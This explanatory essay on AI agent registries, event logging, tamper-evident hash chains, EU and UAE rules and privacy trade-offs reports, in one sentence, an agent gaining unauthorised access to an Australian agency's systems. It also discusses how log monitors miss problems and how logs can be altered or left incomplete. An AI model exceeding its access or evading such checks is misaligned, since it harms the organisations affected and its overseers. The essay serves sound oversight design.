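Automatic listing is valuable because staff in a hurry tend to skip forms. Singh and colleagues describe how an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry automatically appears in Entra, the company's system for managing accounts. Administrators can see the agent there and control its access as they would an employee's. But this covers only agents built with those two tools, so it would miss one that an employee had built with another company's software and run on a laptop. To find that agent, the firm would have to look for indirect signs, such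 as payments to model companies or unexplained use of an API key.

It would be easier to make agents depend on the catalogue. If the accounts mailbox and the payment connector accepted only listed agents, an employee would have to list an agent before the agent could do anything important. The firm could then leave harmless agents unlisted. Staff could still get round the rule by lending an agent their own password, so the rule would work only if the firm also made separate agent accounts easy to obtain.

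ANS can also provide a private catalogue. Under the 2026 draft, an organisation can run its own registration authority and log on its internal network, or pay someone else to run them in its cloud account. A large bank might want the log's tamper-evident history, but a twelve-person joinery firm would probably manage with the hinge platform's list of its agents and a spreadsheet for the rest.

### Incompatible entries, established sellers and the company's edge

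Multiple registries can easily become separate lists. The sales agent might appear in ANS, NANDA and ERC-8004 under three names, and a buyer's agent that searched only one registry would miss agents listed only in the other two. Singh and colleagues call interoperability the critical gap. In *TessIndex*, Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) make the same complaint and propose a new identity system to unify the existing ones, although it could become another separate list.

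Translating between registry formats is easier than transferring trust. The directory service from AGNTCY, a project involving Cisco, can import descriptions written for A2A or MCP. It identifies each record by its hash, so identical copies in two registries have the same identifier and a buyer can fetch either one. For trust, ANS relies on a private certificate authority to issue identity certificates, and a buyer's software needs that authority's root certificate to check them. The ANS draft proposes that registration authorities eventually share a common bundle of root certificates, but lists the federated system as future work. Until then, software that trusts only one authority may be unable to verify a valid entry from another.

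Separate registries also make revocation easier to evade. A fraudulent seller that loses its ANS entry could remain on ERC-8004 or register again under a new domain. For this reason, Drake (2026) argues in *Agent Identity Registry System* for one worldwide registry, in which competing companies, called registrars, would enrol agents. At its two strongest levels, each identity would require its own physical security device, so a seller would need a thousand devices to hold a thousand identities. Agents without a device could still join at a lower level. Nobody could revoke an identity, though. A fraudster's entry and record would both be permanent, and each buyer would decide whether to deal with it.

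Drake's proposal is an individual submission on the IETF's website and has no formal standing there. His company, 1id.com, has already built a version of the service and would benefit if others adopted the design. The ANS draft isn't an IETF standard either. Courtney and colleagues submitted it independently in April, and it expires on 15 October 2026.

Reputation creates a different difficulty, because it favours sellers who already have one. ANS would let scoring services accumulate a domain's history across versions, so an established hinge supplier could replace its sales agent and keep its reputation. A new supplier would have no history, and if purchasing agents accepted only sellers with 100 good reviews, it would never get its first order, however good its hinges were. Making reputation easier to acquire would help newcomers but also fraudsters, and Xiong and colleagues found that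 coordinated fake reviewers were common on ERC-8004. A newcomer could instead offer an independent audit, a deposit or a small first order at its own risk.

Shared registries have one advantage for small sellers. A supplier that leaves a large online marketplace usually can't take its reviews along, whereas any buyer can read ERC-8004 feedback because it is public. But registration may favour a large company's customers. GoDaddy automates the domain checks and DNS changes for domains it manages, while owners of other domains have to make the DNS changes themselves.

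Outsiders also can't read a company catalogue. If the joinery firm listed its purchasing agent in Entra with a £900 limit, the hinge supplier couldn't see the entry. Microsoft planned in 2025 to let organisations recognise one another's agent identities, and ANS allows partner organisations to share a semi-private registry. Both suit a manufacturer and its regular suppliers, who can agree on terms in advance. For a first order with a new supplier, the firm would have to publish part of its catalogue or give its agent a signed statement, such as a delegation token, to present at the checkout.

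## The case for logging every event

The joinery firm's order for the wrong hinges could have passed every check in the earlier proposals, because those measures describe what an agent is and what it may do. Advocates of full event logging focus more on what the agent did, and want whoever runs it to record every step.

Advocates of logging every event mainly argue that nobody can work out what an agent did from its description. A language model may respond differently to the same instruction on different days, and the web pages it reads may have changed. In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, Evin McMullen says "you cannot infer what an agent did from what it was supposed to do". She wants a record, signed at each step, that an auditor can check without relying on the agent or its supplier. She runs a company that sells security for AI agents, so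 she has a commercial interest in this view, but the argument holds regardless.

### What a full log contains

Chan and colleagues describe logs ranging from summaries or samples of an agent's behaviour to a detailed record of all of it, which a regulator might require where the risk is high. A full log of the hinge order would contain at least the following.

| What the log records | In the hinge order | Question it helps to answer |
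|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The owner's message and the platform's standing instructions | Did anyone tell the agent which size to buy? |
| Model and version | The release of 11 June 2026 | Did the fault begin with a new model? |
| Reasoning, where available | The model's notes on why it preferred one supplier | What did the model write before it chose? |
| Tool calls and results | The search, the nine listings and the payment | Was the information already wrong when it arrived? |
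| Approvals | The owner's consent to spend up to £900 | Did a person agree to this purchase? |
| Memory changes | The supplier's name, saved for next time | Will the next order repeat the mistake? |
| Sub-agents started | One, to read the suppliers' terms | Which other entries belong to this task? |

The model's reasoning needs the most caution. Some model companies return only a summary of it, and what a model writes before acting is not always a reliable account of why it acted. If the model wrote "cheapest suitable option", an investigator would still not know what it had counted as suitable. Tool calls are more reliable evidence because they record what the agent sent and received.

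Chan and colleagues would also log changes to the agent itself, such as an update to the model's weights, along with its running time and the computing power it has used. A deployer could use this information to limit how long an agent runs. They add that a user may start a new agent with an old one's memory and purpose, so investigators may have to join the two logs. If the purchasing agent had saved a wrong hinge size in August, October's log would show only that it read the size from memory, and investigators would need August's log to find the origin of the mistake.

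This is also the argument for recording every step instead of only the important ones, since nobody knows beforehand which will turn out to matter. A log limited to purchases would contain one line about the hinges, for a payment that looked normal.

### Five entries from one order

Suppose the agent's memory includes the fact that the joinery firm normally uses 35 mm hinges. A shortened, invented trace (the set of linked log entries for one task) might look like this.

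| Entry | Parent | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 09:56:02 | Agent starts | The owner's message; the model's version; from memory, "hinges, 35 mm" |
| 2 | 1 | 09:56:20 | Agent calls the supplier-search tool | Nine listings, the cheapest being "soft-close hinges, 26 or 35 mm, 400 from £860" |
| 3 | 1 | 09:57:05 | Agent starts a sub-agent | Instruction: "Summarise each supplier's delivery and returns terms" |
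| 4 | 3 | 09:57:41 | Sub-agent reads the cheapest supplier's terms | Page: "Delivery by the 20th. No returns. Offer price for 26 mm only." Summary: "Delivers by the 20th, no returns" |
| 5 | 1 | 10:00:00 | Agent orders and pays | 400 hinges at the offer price, £860 |

The agent had the right size from the start, and the listing was vague but not false. The sub-agent read that the price applied only to the smaller hinge but left this out of its summary. Entry 3 shows that the platform had instructed it to report only on delivery and returns. A better model might have mentioned the size anyway, but the simplest repair is to change the instruction. With only entries 1 and 5, nobody could tell whether the search tool, the sub-agent or the platform's instruction was at fault.

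Several programs write these entries, so each entry needs a way to refer to the others. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use to record what their software does, calls each timed operation a span. All spans in a task share a trace ID, and each span also has its own span ID and its parent's. Because entry 4 has entry 3 as its parent, a program can draw the task as a tree with the sub-agent's work on a separate branch. A reader can then see that the agent itself never read the supplier's terms.

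OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add common names for the contents of a span. They cover the kind of operation (a request to a model, a tool call or the start of an agent), the model requested, the model that answered, the tool's name and the amount of text processed. An auditor can therefore run the same search on two platforms' logs. Because the text of prompts and answers may be long or sensitive, the conventions leave it out unless the developer chooses to include it. A platform that kept this default would record that its sub-agent had used the model at 09:57, but not the words "26 mm only".

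When a task moves to another company's machines, the calling program can send the trace ID in a header, and the other company's software can attach that ID to its own spans. If the search company did this for entry 2, an investigator could see how it had ranked the nine listings, but only if the company kept those spans and agreed to share them.

### How a log works as a safety control

A log does nothing by itself. It can reduce harm in five ways, all of which depend on someone using it.

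Monitoring software can read events as they arrive and stop the next one. A program that compared each order with the size in memory could have held the payment between entries 4 and 5. Chan and colleagues suggest flagging agents that start many sub-agents, use a lot of computing power or make unusually large transactions. The deployer could then pause the agent until the user confirmed the action, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Some problems appear only across several agents. If many sellers' agents raised their prices together, they might be colluding, and a monitor could detect this only by combining events from all of them.

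Investigators can use the log to reconstruct what went wrong. The hinge trace takes a few minutes to read. Without it, the joinery firm's only evidence would be the hinges and the card payment, and the platform could only guess at the cause by rerunning the agent on web pages that might have changed.

A log can also connect an act to a party that would rather deny it. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists such denials, for example of a financial transfer, among the main threats in dealings between agents. It attributes them to unsigned traces and to logs that someone can alter. The system it proposes would sign every action with a private key held in a protected part of the software and link the records so that changes are detectable. The design has no published performance results, so its overhead on a platform with millions of events is unknown. In the hinge case, entry 3 would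 strengthen the joinery firm's claim against the platform, which wrote the faulty instruction.

The same entry can help the platform fix the fault. The platform could add "and any conditions on size or price" to the instruction, then test the new version on the nine saved pages. It could also search its log for other orders where the summary left out a size mentioned in the supplier's terms, and warn those customers before their boxes arrived. Chan and colleagues note that logs can reveal new kinds of behaviour for monitors to look for, so investigating one bad order could help prevent others.

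Deterrence is the least certain of the five. A platform that expects a court to read its instructions may write them more carefully, and an employee may hesitate to use an agent for fraud if the log will contain the request. These are reasonable guesses based on how people behave under other kinds of record-keeping, but the case for logging does not depend on them. A purchasing agent has no salary or reputation to lose, so logging could probably deter only the people responsible for it.

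### Two million events a day

Monitoring is one use of a log, but it can also work without one. Chan and colleagues report that some cloud companies let business customers use language models without logging, subject to real-time checks for abuse. In practice, "no logging" could mean deleting records after a short delay, which was 72 hours in Google's case. A monitor that keeps no records can block a suspicious payment, but if the customer complains, nobody can look up what triggered the block. A log that nobody monitors keeps the records, but problems can go unnoticed. The hinge trace would have been complete by one second past ten on 2 October, but nobody would have opened it until the box arrived on the 20th.

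Logging every event takes few resources compared with reading the logs. Suppose a platform handles 10,000 tasks a day, each with 200 events of 2 KB. It would log 2 million events a day, or 4 GB. Six months of logs would take up about 730 GB, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

No team could read 2 million events a day, so a monitor has to select some for people to check. Suppose five of those events are real problems, and the monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

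| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems flagged | 5 × 0.9 | 4.5 on average |
| False alerts | About 2,000,000 × 0.001 | About 2,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4.5 ÷ 2,004.5 | About 0.2% |

Reviewers would have to check about 445 alerts to find each real problem. At two minutes per alert, a day's alerts would take 67 hours to review, more than eight people could do in a working day. After a few hundred false alarms, many reviewers would start to dismiss alerts without much thought, just as users habitually click "allow".

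A monitor that is right about 99.9% of harmless events gives poor results here because only five events in 2 million are real problems. If the platform cut the false alert rate to 0.001%, there would be 20 false alerts a day, and about 18% of all alerts would be real. The platform could also check only payments. With one payment per task, the original error rate would produce about 10 false alerts a day, and 31% of alerts would be real, provided that all five problems showed up as odd payments.

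The order for the wrong hinges wouldn't have shown up that way. A sensible platform would therefore record every event, monitor the few kinds that can do serious damage quickly, and keep the rest for people with specific questions. Finding everything the agent did for the joinery firm on 2 October is far easier than looking for anything suspicious.

Answering even a specific question can involve a lot of reading. Zorz (2026) calculates in *Halo-record* that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to read the roughly 17,600 actions in July's intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

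### Hash chains and outside witnesses

The platform writes the hinge log and has a reason to alter it, because entry 3 shows that the platform's own instruction was at fault. Someone there could change the entry to "Summarise each supplier's delivery, returns and size terms". The sub-agent would then appear to have ignored a clear request, and the model company would look responsible.

A hash chain makes such a change detectable by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

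h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. The table below gives made-up hashes for the five entries, shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after a change to entry 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | 90ab | 90ab |
| 3 | d27f | 61b8 |
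| 4 | 3a05 | ee43 |
| 5 | b8c6 | 072d |

If the platform changed only the words of entry 3, the stored hash, d27f, would no longer match them. If it also replaced d27f with 61b8, entry 4 would fail the check, because its hash, 3a05, was calculated using d27f. To hide the change, the platform would have to recalculate every hash from entry 3 onwards.

That is easy, because the formula contains no secret and a computer can recalculate five hashes in far less than a second. The result would be a consistent log ending in 072d. Signing the entries wouldn't help if the platform held the signing key, since it could sign the new versions too.

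The newest hash therefore has to be kept somewhere the platform can't change it. Suppose the platform had sent b8c6 to the joinery firm at 10:01. When the firm received the log weeks later, it could recalculate the chain, get 072d instead of b8c6, and know that someone had altered the record, though not which entry had changed.

Few customers will want to collect hashes, so a separate witness would usually do this job. A witness run by the platform would be no use to the joinery firm. Zorz explains that the witness needs to store only the newest hash and the number of records, at regular intervals. A later reader will need the record count to find the point in the log that the hash belongs to, since the log will have grown. Anything the platform has written since the witness last stored a hash remains unprotected. If the witness stored one each midnight, the platform would have 14 hours to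 rewrite the hinge order.

Zorz describes halo-record, a small open-source program by Brian Kuan that keeps such a chain for an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. It can also take in OpenTelemetry spans. It stores hashes and edited summaries of the values an agent handles, which is meant to keep passwords and personal details out of the log but may also remove what an investigator needs. If the log held only a hash of the supplier's terms, the joinery firm could confirm that a saved copy of the page was the one the sub-agent had read, but without a copy it couldn't recover the words "26 mm only".

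Kuan told Zorz that most of the program's users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. He expects sellers of agents to adopt such logs because they help close deals with cautious customers, and he says AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logs. He also plans to earn money by running a witness service.

If a platform kept a single chain for all its customers, the joinery firm would need every later entry, including other customers', to check its own entries against the newest hash. The platform could instead keep a separate chain for each task, or hash entries in pairs, as ANS does in its transparency log. With pairwise hashing, the firm could check an entry in a log of 2 million using only that entry and 21 hashes.

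No chain can prove that the platform recorded everything. If a programmer had switched off logging for sub-agents, the software would never have written entry 4. The log would have four correctly linked entries, and the witness would hold the right hash and a count of four. Every check would pass, even though the trace would show a sub-agent starting but nothing about what it did.

To find a missing event, someone has to compare the log with another party's record. The supplier's web server would probably have recorded a visit to its terms page at 09:57:41. Software can also make omissions harder. If the payment connector rejected any request without a receipt from the log, the agent could not pay through it without leaving a record. This would not affect steps that don't use the connector, such as reading a web page.

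Where the recorder runs also matters, because an agent that can edit its own log might do so by mistake or because an attacker has hijacked it. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, by a developer who is building a tool to do this, recommends signing each action with a key the agent doesn't hold and storing the receipt where the agent can't access it. This protects the log from the agent, but an outside witness is still needed to protect it from the platform.

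### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains logging duties for high-risk systems, but they don't yet apply. The Act's terms differ slightly from those used in research on agents. A "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system in its work. For a hiring agent, the provider might be an agent-building platform and the deployer would be the employer.

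| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Where relevant, describe in the instructions how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

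Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to following its performance after it goes on the market, and to letting deployers monitor its operation.

Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for a hiring agent and doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or sub-agents, so a provider has to decide how much of a trace the three purposes require. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* offers engineers one interpretation. It recommends logging each use of the model to find the inputs that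 cause unwanted behaviour, and using a unique run ID to reconstruct how the model itself was produced.

The European Commission's *Article 13* page covers the instructions that come with a system, which matter because an employer can't interpret a log full of unexplained codes. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on personal data, set a different period. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also keep logs for at least six months and inform providers and authorities about risks and incidents.

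Six months is short for the hiring agent that Chan and colleagues describe, whose bias might take years to show. The wording about the system's purpose could support a longer period for hiring, but an employer that wants to save money or limit its legal exposure will probably start from the minimum.

The phrase "under its control" leaves another gap. An employer that uses an agent on a platform's machines may hold no logs, and the platform may hold none for a sub-agent that runs elsewhere. Both could comply with the retention rules even if part of the trace is missing.

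These duties were to apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws of their own, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

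Most systems already on the market by the new dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An agent platform that replaces its model every few months could soon lose the exemption if regulators count each new model as a significant design change, but might keep it for years if they don't.

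The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay partly to late technical standards. Help Net Security's article identified two relevant drafts, both unfinished in April 2026. The European one, prEN 18229-1, covers logging and human oversight, and the international one, ISO/IEC DIS 24970, covers logging by AI systems. A finished standard could specify which events a provider should record and in what form. Until then, two hiring platforms could keep very different logs and both believe they were following Article 12.

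Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. Help Net Security's contributor goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if its owner could have secretly altered it. An ordinary log would still have helped the platform find its faulty instruction, and a log that damages its owner's case is believable because the owner had good reason to change it. The argument is much stronger when a company relies on its own log to show that it did nothing wrong.

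### The UAE's control tower

The United Arab Emirates has announced a broader logging requirement for its federal government. In October 2026 Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said every federal AI agent would have to connect to a central "control tower". According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, the system will log each agent's actions and reasoning, and people and AI systems will continuously audit the records to check that agents stay within their authority.

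The UAE wants agents to handle half of its federal services and operations within two years, and its first agents already work in areas including procurement and tax auditing. In November the Cabinet approved a strategy for this and a shared platform, FedAI, on which government bodies can build and run their agents. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, describes a single gateway to the platform. A shared platform would make central logging much easier, because agents built on it could send their events in one format from the start.

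A government can impose event logging on its own departments more easily than on private companies, because it decides which agents the departments may run and can refuse to connect any agent that doesn't send its events to the control tower. If one department's agent passed work to another's, the central log could record what both agents did. This is difficult to arrange between a joinery firm's platform and an unrelated supplier.

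Al Olama described the control tower in a panel discussion, and the published account of his remarks gives no technical details, such as how long the government will keep the records, what the auditors' error rates are or how the system will prevent changes to the log. He said that the log would include every "specific thought" an agent has, but it can contain only the reasoning that the model writes down and its developer makes available. Because problems are rare, even a low error rate in continuous auditing would also produce many false alarms, on a far larger scale than on a platform with 10,000 tasks a day.

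McMullen supports the control tower and argues that governments need to hold their own records. She cites a case in Australia, where an agency learned from OpenAI in September 2026 that one of the company's agents had gained unauthorised access to the agency's infrastructure in June. The control tower would let the UAE's government keep its own record of its agents, but it would not cover an outside company's agent like the one in Australia.

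Al Olama also said that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible if the agent harms a citizen. The citizen may need the log to hold the institution responsible. Someone who disputed a tax agent's decision would be relying on the government for both the decision and the record of how the agent reached it, unless a court or another independent body held the log's newest hash.

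## The case against broad visibility: privacy and concentration of power

Critics of broad visibility argue that when agents run people's errands, a record of the agent is also a record of the person, and that whoever holds millions of such records gains power over the people in them. Someone who would want a complete record of a tax agent's actions when disputing its decision might still object to such a record of the agent that handles their own shopping, appointments and letters. Chan and colleagues, who set out many of the visibility measures, share the concerns about both privacy and power. They note that agents may be easier to watch than people because an agent's actions already pass through a deployer.

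### An order for hinges and an errand about epilepsy

A leaked hinge order would be a nuisance to the joinery firm, but other tasks are far more sensitive. Suppose a warehouse supervisor has just learned that she has epilepsy. She asks a personal agent to find a neurologist with evening appointments, check whether she may still drive, and book an employment lawyer because she fears losing her job. She adds that her employer must not find out.

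| What an observer has | The hinge order | The epilepsy errand |
|---|---|---|
| One request, with an identifier that changes every time | An agent bought 400 hinges | An agent asked a clinic about evening appointments |
| Requests to several services, linked by a lasting identifier | The firm's suppliers, order sizes and timing, and perhaps that it has won a large kitchen contract | A neurology clinic, a page about driving with epilepsy and an employment lawyer, all in one afternoon |
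| The full log | The £900 limit and everything the agent remembers about the firm | The diagnosis, her fears about her job and her wish to keep both secret |

An advertising company with records from all three sites could link the requests without breaking into anything. The clinic's booking form contains the supervisor's name, even though the identifier doesn't. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) points out that older identity systems relied on such matching being hard for anyone but a state. AI models can now easily extract and match identifiers across different kinds of document.

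An identifier can reveal private information even if nobody links it to other data. Flanagan mentions people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. If a product served only those people, its name on a request would disclose the user's disability to every site that received the request.

The full log is the most revealing because it contains instructions as well as actions. A browsing history might show that someone looked at several airlines. In Flanagan's example, the agent's instructions would show that they wanted a flight under a certain price that suited a medical condition and got them to a job interview their employer didn't know about.

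The supervisor can't easily protect herself by saying less. *PromptPET* (2026) explains that a language model has to receive the request in readable form, whereas a browser's maker is not normally involved in what a user does on a page. An agent also performs better the more its user reveals. Companies may also keep data in their safety checks after the user has deleted it. Splitting the errand between several agents may not help either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that protections designed for a person using one agent may be inadequate for someone who uses separate agents for scheduling, money and browsing. A Thursday appointment, a payment to a clinic and a search about driving would together reveal far more than any one of them alone.

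### Approved deployers and other gatekeepers

Suppose banks and large shops admit only agents from certified deployers. If the joinery firm ran an open model on its own computer, these businesses would turn its agent away, and the firm would probably move to a big platform. Chan and colleagues worry that such users would have to accept whatever the certified deployers did. Those companies might log far more than necessary, perhaps because a government demanded it or because they had gained too much influence over their regulator. Their agents might also work badly in a language with few speakers. A single failure would also do more harm as more people came to depend on a few deployers.

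Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, already has some of this gatekeeping power. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* objects that the company alone decides which AI crawlers go on its block list, and could be tempted to block a partner's competitor. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* argues that if websites treat a place in one network's registry as the sign of a good agent, new and unusual agents start at a disadvantage. Neither article gives an example of Cloudflare abusing its power.

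Cloudflare has proposed a registry format that lets anyone publish a list of agents' keys for any website to import, and it hopes many independent curators will emerge. The partners listed in Cloudflare's *The age of agents* include Goose, an open-source agent designed to run on the user's own computer, so signing need not exclude people who avoid the big platforms. But a shop owner with no time to compare curators will probably accept the default list, in which case the open format does little to spread power.

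Some proposals raise a larger worry because they would have compute providers identify customers that run large numbers of agents. Chan and colleagues point out that a handful of companies dominate the compute market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Poor security at one of these companies could also expose the customer information it had collected.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the argument furthest. The abolition of slavery and women's suffrage both required people to challenge those in power, and the paper suggests that many such advances might never have happened under perfect surveillance and automated enforcement. A modern campaign might use agents to book halls, write to supporters and collect donations, and the platform's logs would then contain a list of the campaign's members. Phone and payment records already reveal some of this,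 so agent logs would add to an existing power instead of creating a new one. Still, the objection applies even to a government people trust today, because a later one could inherit the records.

### Confidential work and no-retention terms

Businesses object to logs because their prompts contain secrets. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a 2025 case in which a startup's agent accidentally disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition.

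In June 2026 Anthropic began to keep prompts and answers from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days, and some large customers resisted. According to Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, Palantir pressed for a permanent guarantee of no retention, Nvidia restricted Anthropic's models to less sensitive work, and Booz Allen barred its staff from using the commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software.

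Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company wanted the data because a sophisticated attacker can spread a task across many sessions and accounts. A monitor that checks each exchange and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. OpenAI accepts that some risks become visible only across several interactions. It still promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention, and previewed automated checks on content that its staff cannot read.

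By late November the two companies' terms had become more similar. The table draws on the companies' own pages and on Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

| | OpenAI's programming interface | Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models |
|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days |
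| No retention | Only with OpenAI's approval, which it can withdraw for particular models | A temporary option for eligible organisations |
| Longer-term alternative | Automated checks on content in the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's under the customer's keys | 30 days' storage in the customer's cloud account, with occasional automated scans |
| What the company learns when the software finds a problem | The type and severity of the activity | That an alert has occurred, but not the data behind it |

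These terms don't cover everything an agent does. According to its data controls page, OpenAI doesn't offer no retention for its agent interface and keeps the data stored there until the customer deletes it. Data that an agent sends to an outside MCP tool falls under the tool provider's policy. Even if the hinge platform had a no-retention agreement with its model company, the search company could still keep the query.

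The agreements also favour organisations with lawyers and purchasing departments. OpenAI makes its promise to eligible customers of its programming interface, so a bank can negotiate protection for its merger plans. The supervisor, who uses a consumer app, has to accept the standard terms when she shares her diagnosis.

Businesses can also respond to stricter retention rules by leaving the model company. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more of them are looking to open models. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Global Security Mag that logging is a basic part of security and that the outcry will fade, as it did over cloud storage. But for the most sensitive work he recommends running an open model locally, as his own company does. The model company cannot monitor work that customers move to local models, so a stricter retention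 rule can reduce how much activity it sees.

### Agent logs under data protection law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a log that contains information about an identifiable person is personal data. An organisation must have a specific purpose for collecting such data, collect only what that purpose requires, and keep it no longer than necessary. Health data, such as the supervisor's diagnosis, has extra protection. TrustArc's *Best Practices* (2026) lists these principles among the rules behind the French regulator's non-binding guidance on agents, published in August.

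According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, wants clear rules on what an agent may store, why and for how long. It warns that keeping large amounts of data "just in case" can conflict with the GDPR, and it regards excessive logs as a risk in themselves. This directly challenges the main argument for logging every step, which is that nobody knows in advance which step will matter.

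People can also ask to see, correct or delete their data, including data in logs. IAPP's *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI* argues that a full trace makes such requests easier to answer, because it shows which components handled the data and where they sent it. That is a good reason to record how data moves, but doing so doesn't always require keeping the data itself. A log could record that the agent sent health information to a clinic at 17:42 without repeating the diagnosis.

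Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks every later link, so a platform that may have to delete text can store it separately and put only its hash in the chain. When the supervisor asks for deletion, the platform erases the text and the chain still passes its checks. The platform should add a random string to the text before hashing it, and erase that string too. Otherwise, someone could hash a list of common diagnoses and look for a match. After the deletion, an investigator could still confirm that the entry had existed but could no longer read it.

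### Asking why, then collecting less

In December 2026 Flanagan proposed first asking why anyone wants to identify an agent. If the hinge supplier wants to stop agents from overloading its website, it can limit requests from each platform. If it wants to be paid, it needs a valid payment. If it might later have to sue, it needs to know that someone can name the buyer when a court asks. None of these purposes requires sending the buyer's name with every request. Advocates of visibility have suggested several ways to give each party only the information it needs.

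One option is to collect more data where the risk is higher. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents trading on financial markets might need at least as much monitoring as human traders, and that scientific platforms handling pathogens should have priority for identifiers. Visibility measures could also apply to business uses before personal ones. This approach would collect less about the supervisor, whose errand endangers nobody else. It works less well for a hiring agent, which can do serious harm and also handles thousands of applicants' personal details. Investigators would also lack detailed records of any case that looked harmless at the start, as the £860 hinge order did.

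Another approach is to keep the records but restrict access to them. Chan and colleagues would vary how much detail a person can see and how many records they can open. The person might see statistics, records without names, or records with names. They might have access to everything, to the results of approved searches, or to particular records after giving a compelling reason, possibly to an independent adjudicator. The joinery firm could read its own trace in full, while a regulator studying misleading listings could search records, without names, of orders from one supplier. Naming only those above a threshold has a precedent in the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets and collects identifying information on traders whose transactions exceed a set size so that it can combine their accounts.

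Removing names from logs protects people less than it might seem to. OpenAI has trained a model to find names, addresses, account numbers and passwords in text, which would help a platform clean its logs. But someone who knew that a local warehouse supervisor had recently stopped driving could still recognise her from a record with no name in it. Restricting access still leaves data that a thief, or a future government with different rules, could obtain. It also hampers investigators, mostly by delaying them, but also because it is hard to justify requesting a record before knowing what is in it.

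Statistics offer stronger protection if the platform adds random noise to them. Under differential privacy, including or leaving out any one person can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose a regulator asks how many customers bought from a misleading listing, and the platform chooses an ε of 0.5, which limits the factor to about 1.65. The platform can meet this limit by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, or 2. The published count will then be within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time.

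An error of 6 hardly matters if 1,000 customers bought from the listing, but if only five did, the noise could hide them completely. Each further answer about the same people also weakens their privacy. Ten answers at this setting give a total ε of 5 and a factor of about 148, so the regulator has to limit how many questions it asks. Statistics can therefore show how much people rely on agents, but an investigator can't use them to find one bad order, and they are least reliable for the rare events that monitors look for.

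### Proving a spending limit without giving a name

The delegation token for the hinge order named the joinery firm as the principal. A credential with selective disclosure would let the agent prove that someone had authorised the payment and keep the name hidden. The firm's identity provider would write down each fact separately, add a different random string, called a salt, to each one, and calculate a hash:

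h = H(salt || fact)

It would then sign the list of hashes and give the agent the signed list, the facts and the salts. At the checkout, the agent would send the whole signed list but only the facts it chose to reveal, with their salts.

| Fact in the credential | What the supplier receives |
|---|---|
| The buyer is the joinery firm | Hash only |
| The owner approved the purchase | Hash only |
| The agent may pay up to £800 | Hash only |
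| The agent may pay up to £880 | The fact and its salt |
| The agent may pay up to £900 | Hash only |
| The credential expires at 11:00 | The fact and its salt |
| The agent's public key | The fact and its salt |

The supplier hashes the three facts it has received, finds the results in the list and checks the identity provider's signature. It also checks that the agent has signed the order with the matching private key, so that a thief can't use a copied credential. The supplier then knows that a customer of this provider has authorised at least £880, which is enough for an £860 order. It doesn't know who the customer is or that the true limit is £900. If the hashes were unsalted, it could identify the customer by hashing the name of every joinery firm in the company register until one matched.

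However, the list of hashes is itself an identifier. If the agent showed the same list to two shops, they could tell that they had the same customer. The provider can prevent this by issuing a batch of single-use credentials, each with new salts and keys. But then the shops also couldn't tell that an agent had spent £860 at each of them, so the payment company would have to enforce the overall limit. Zero-knowledge proofs, a more advanced method, can show that a valid signature exists without revealing it, so that even the provider can't recognise the credential later.

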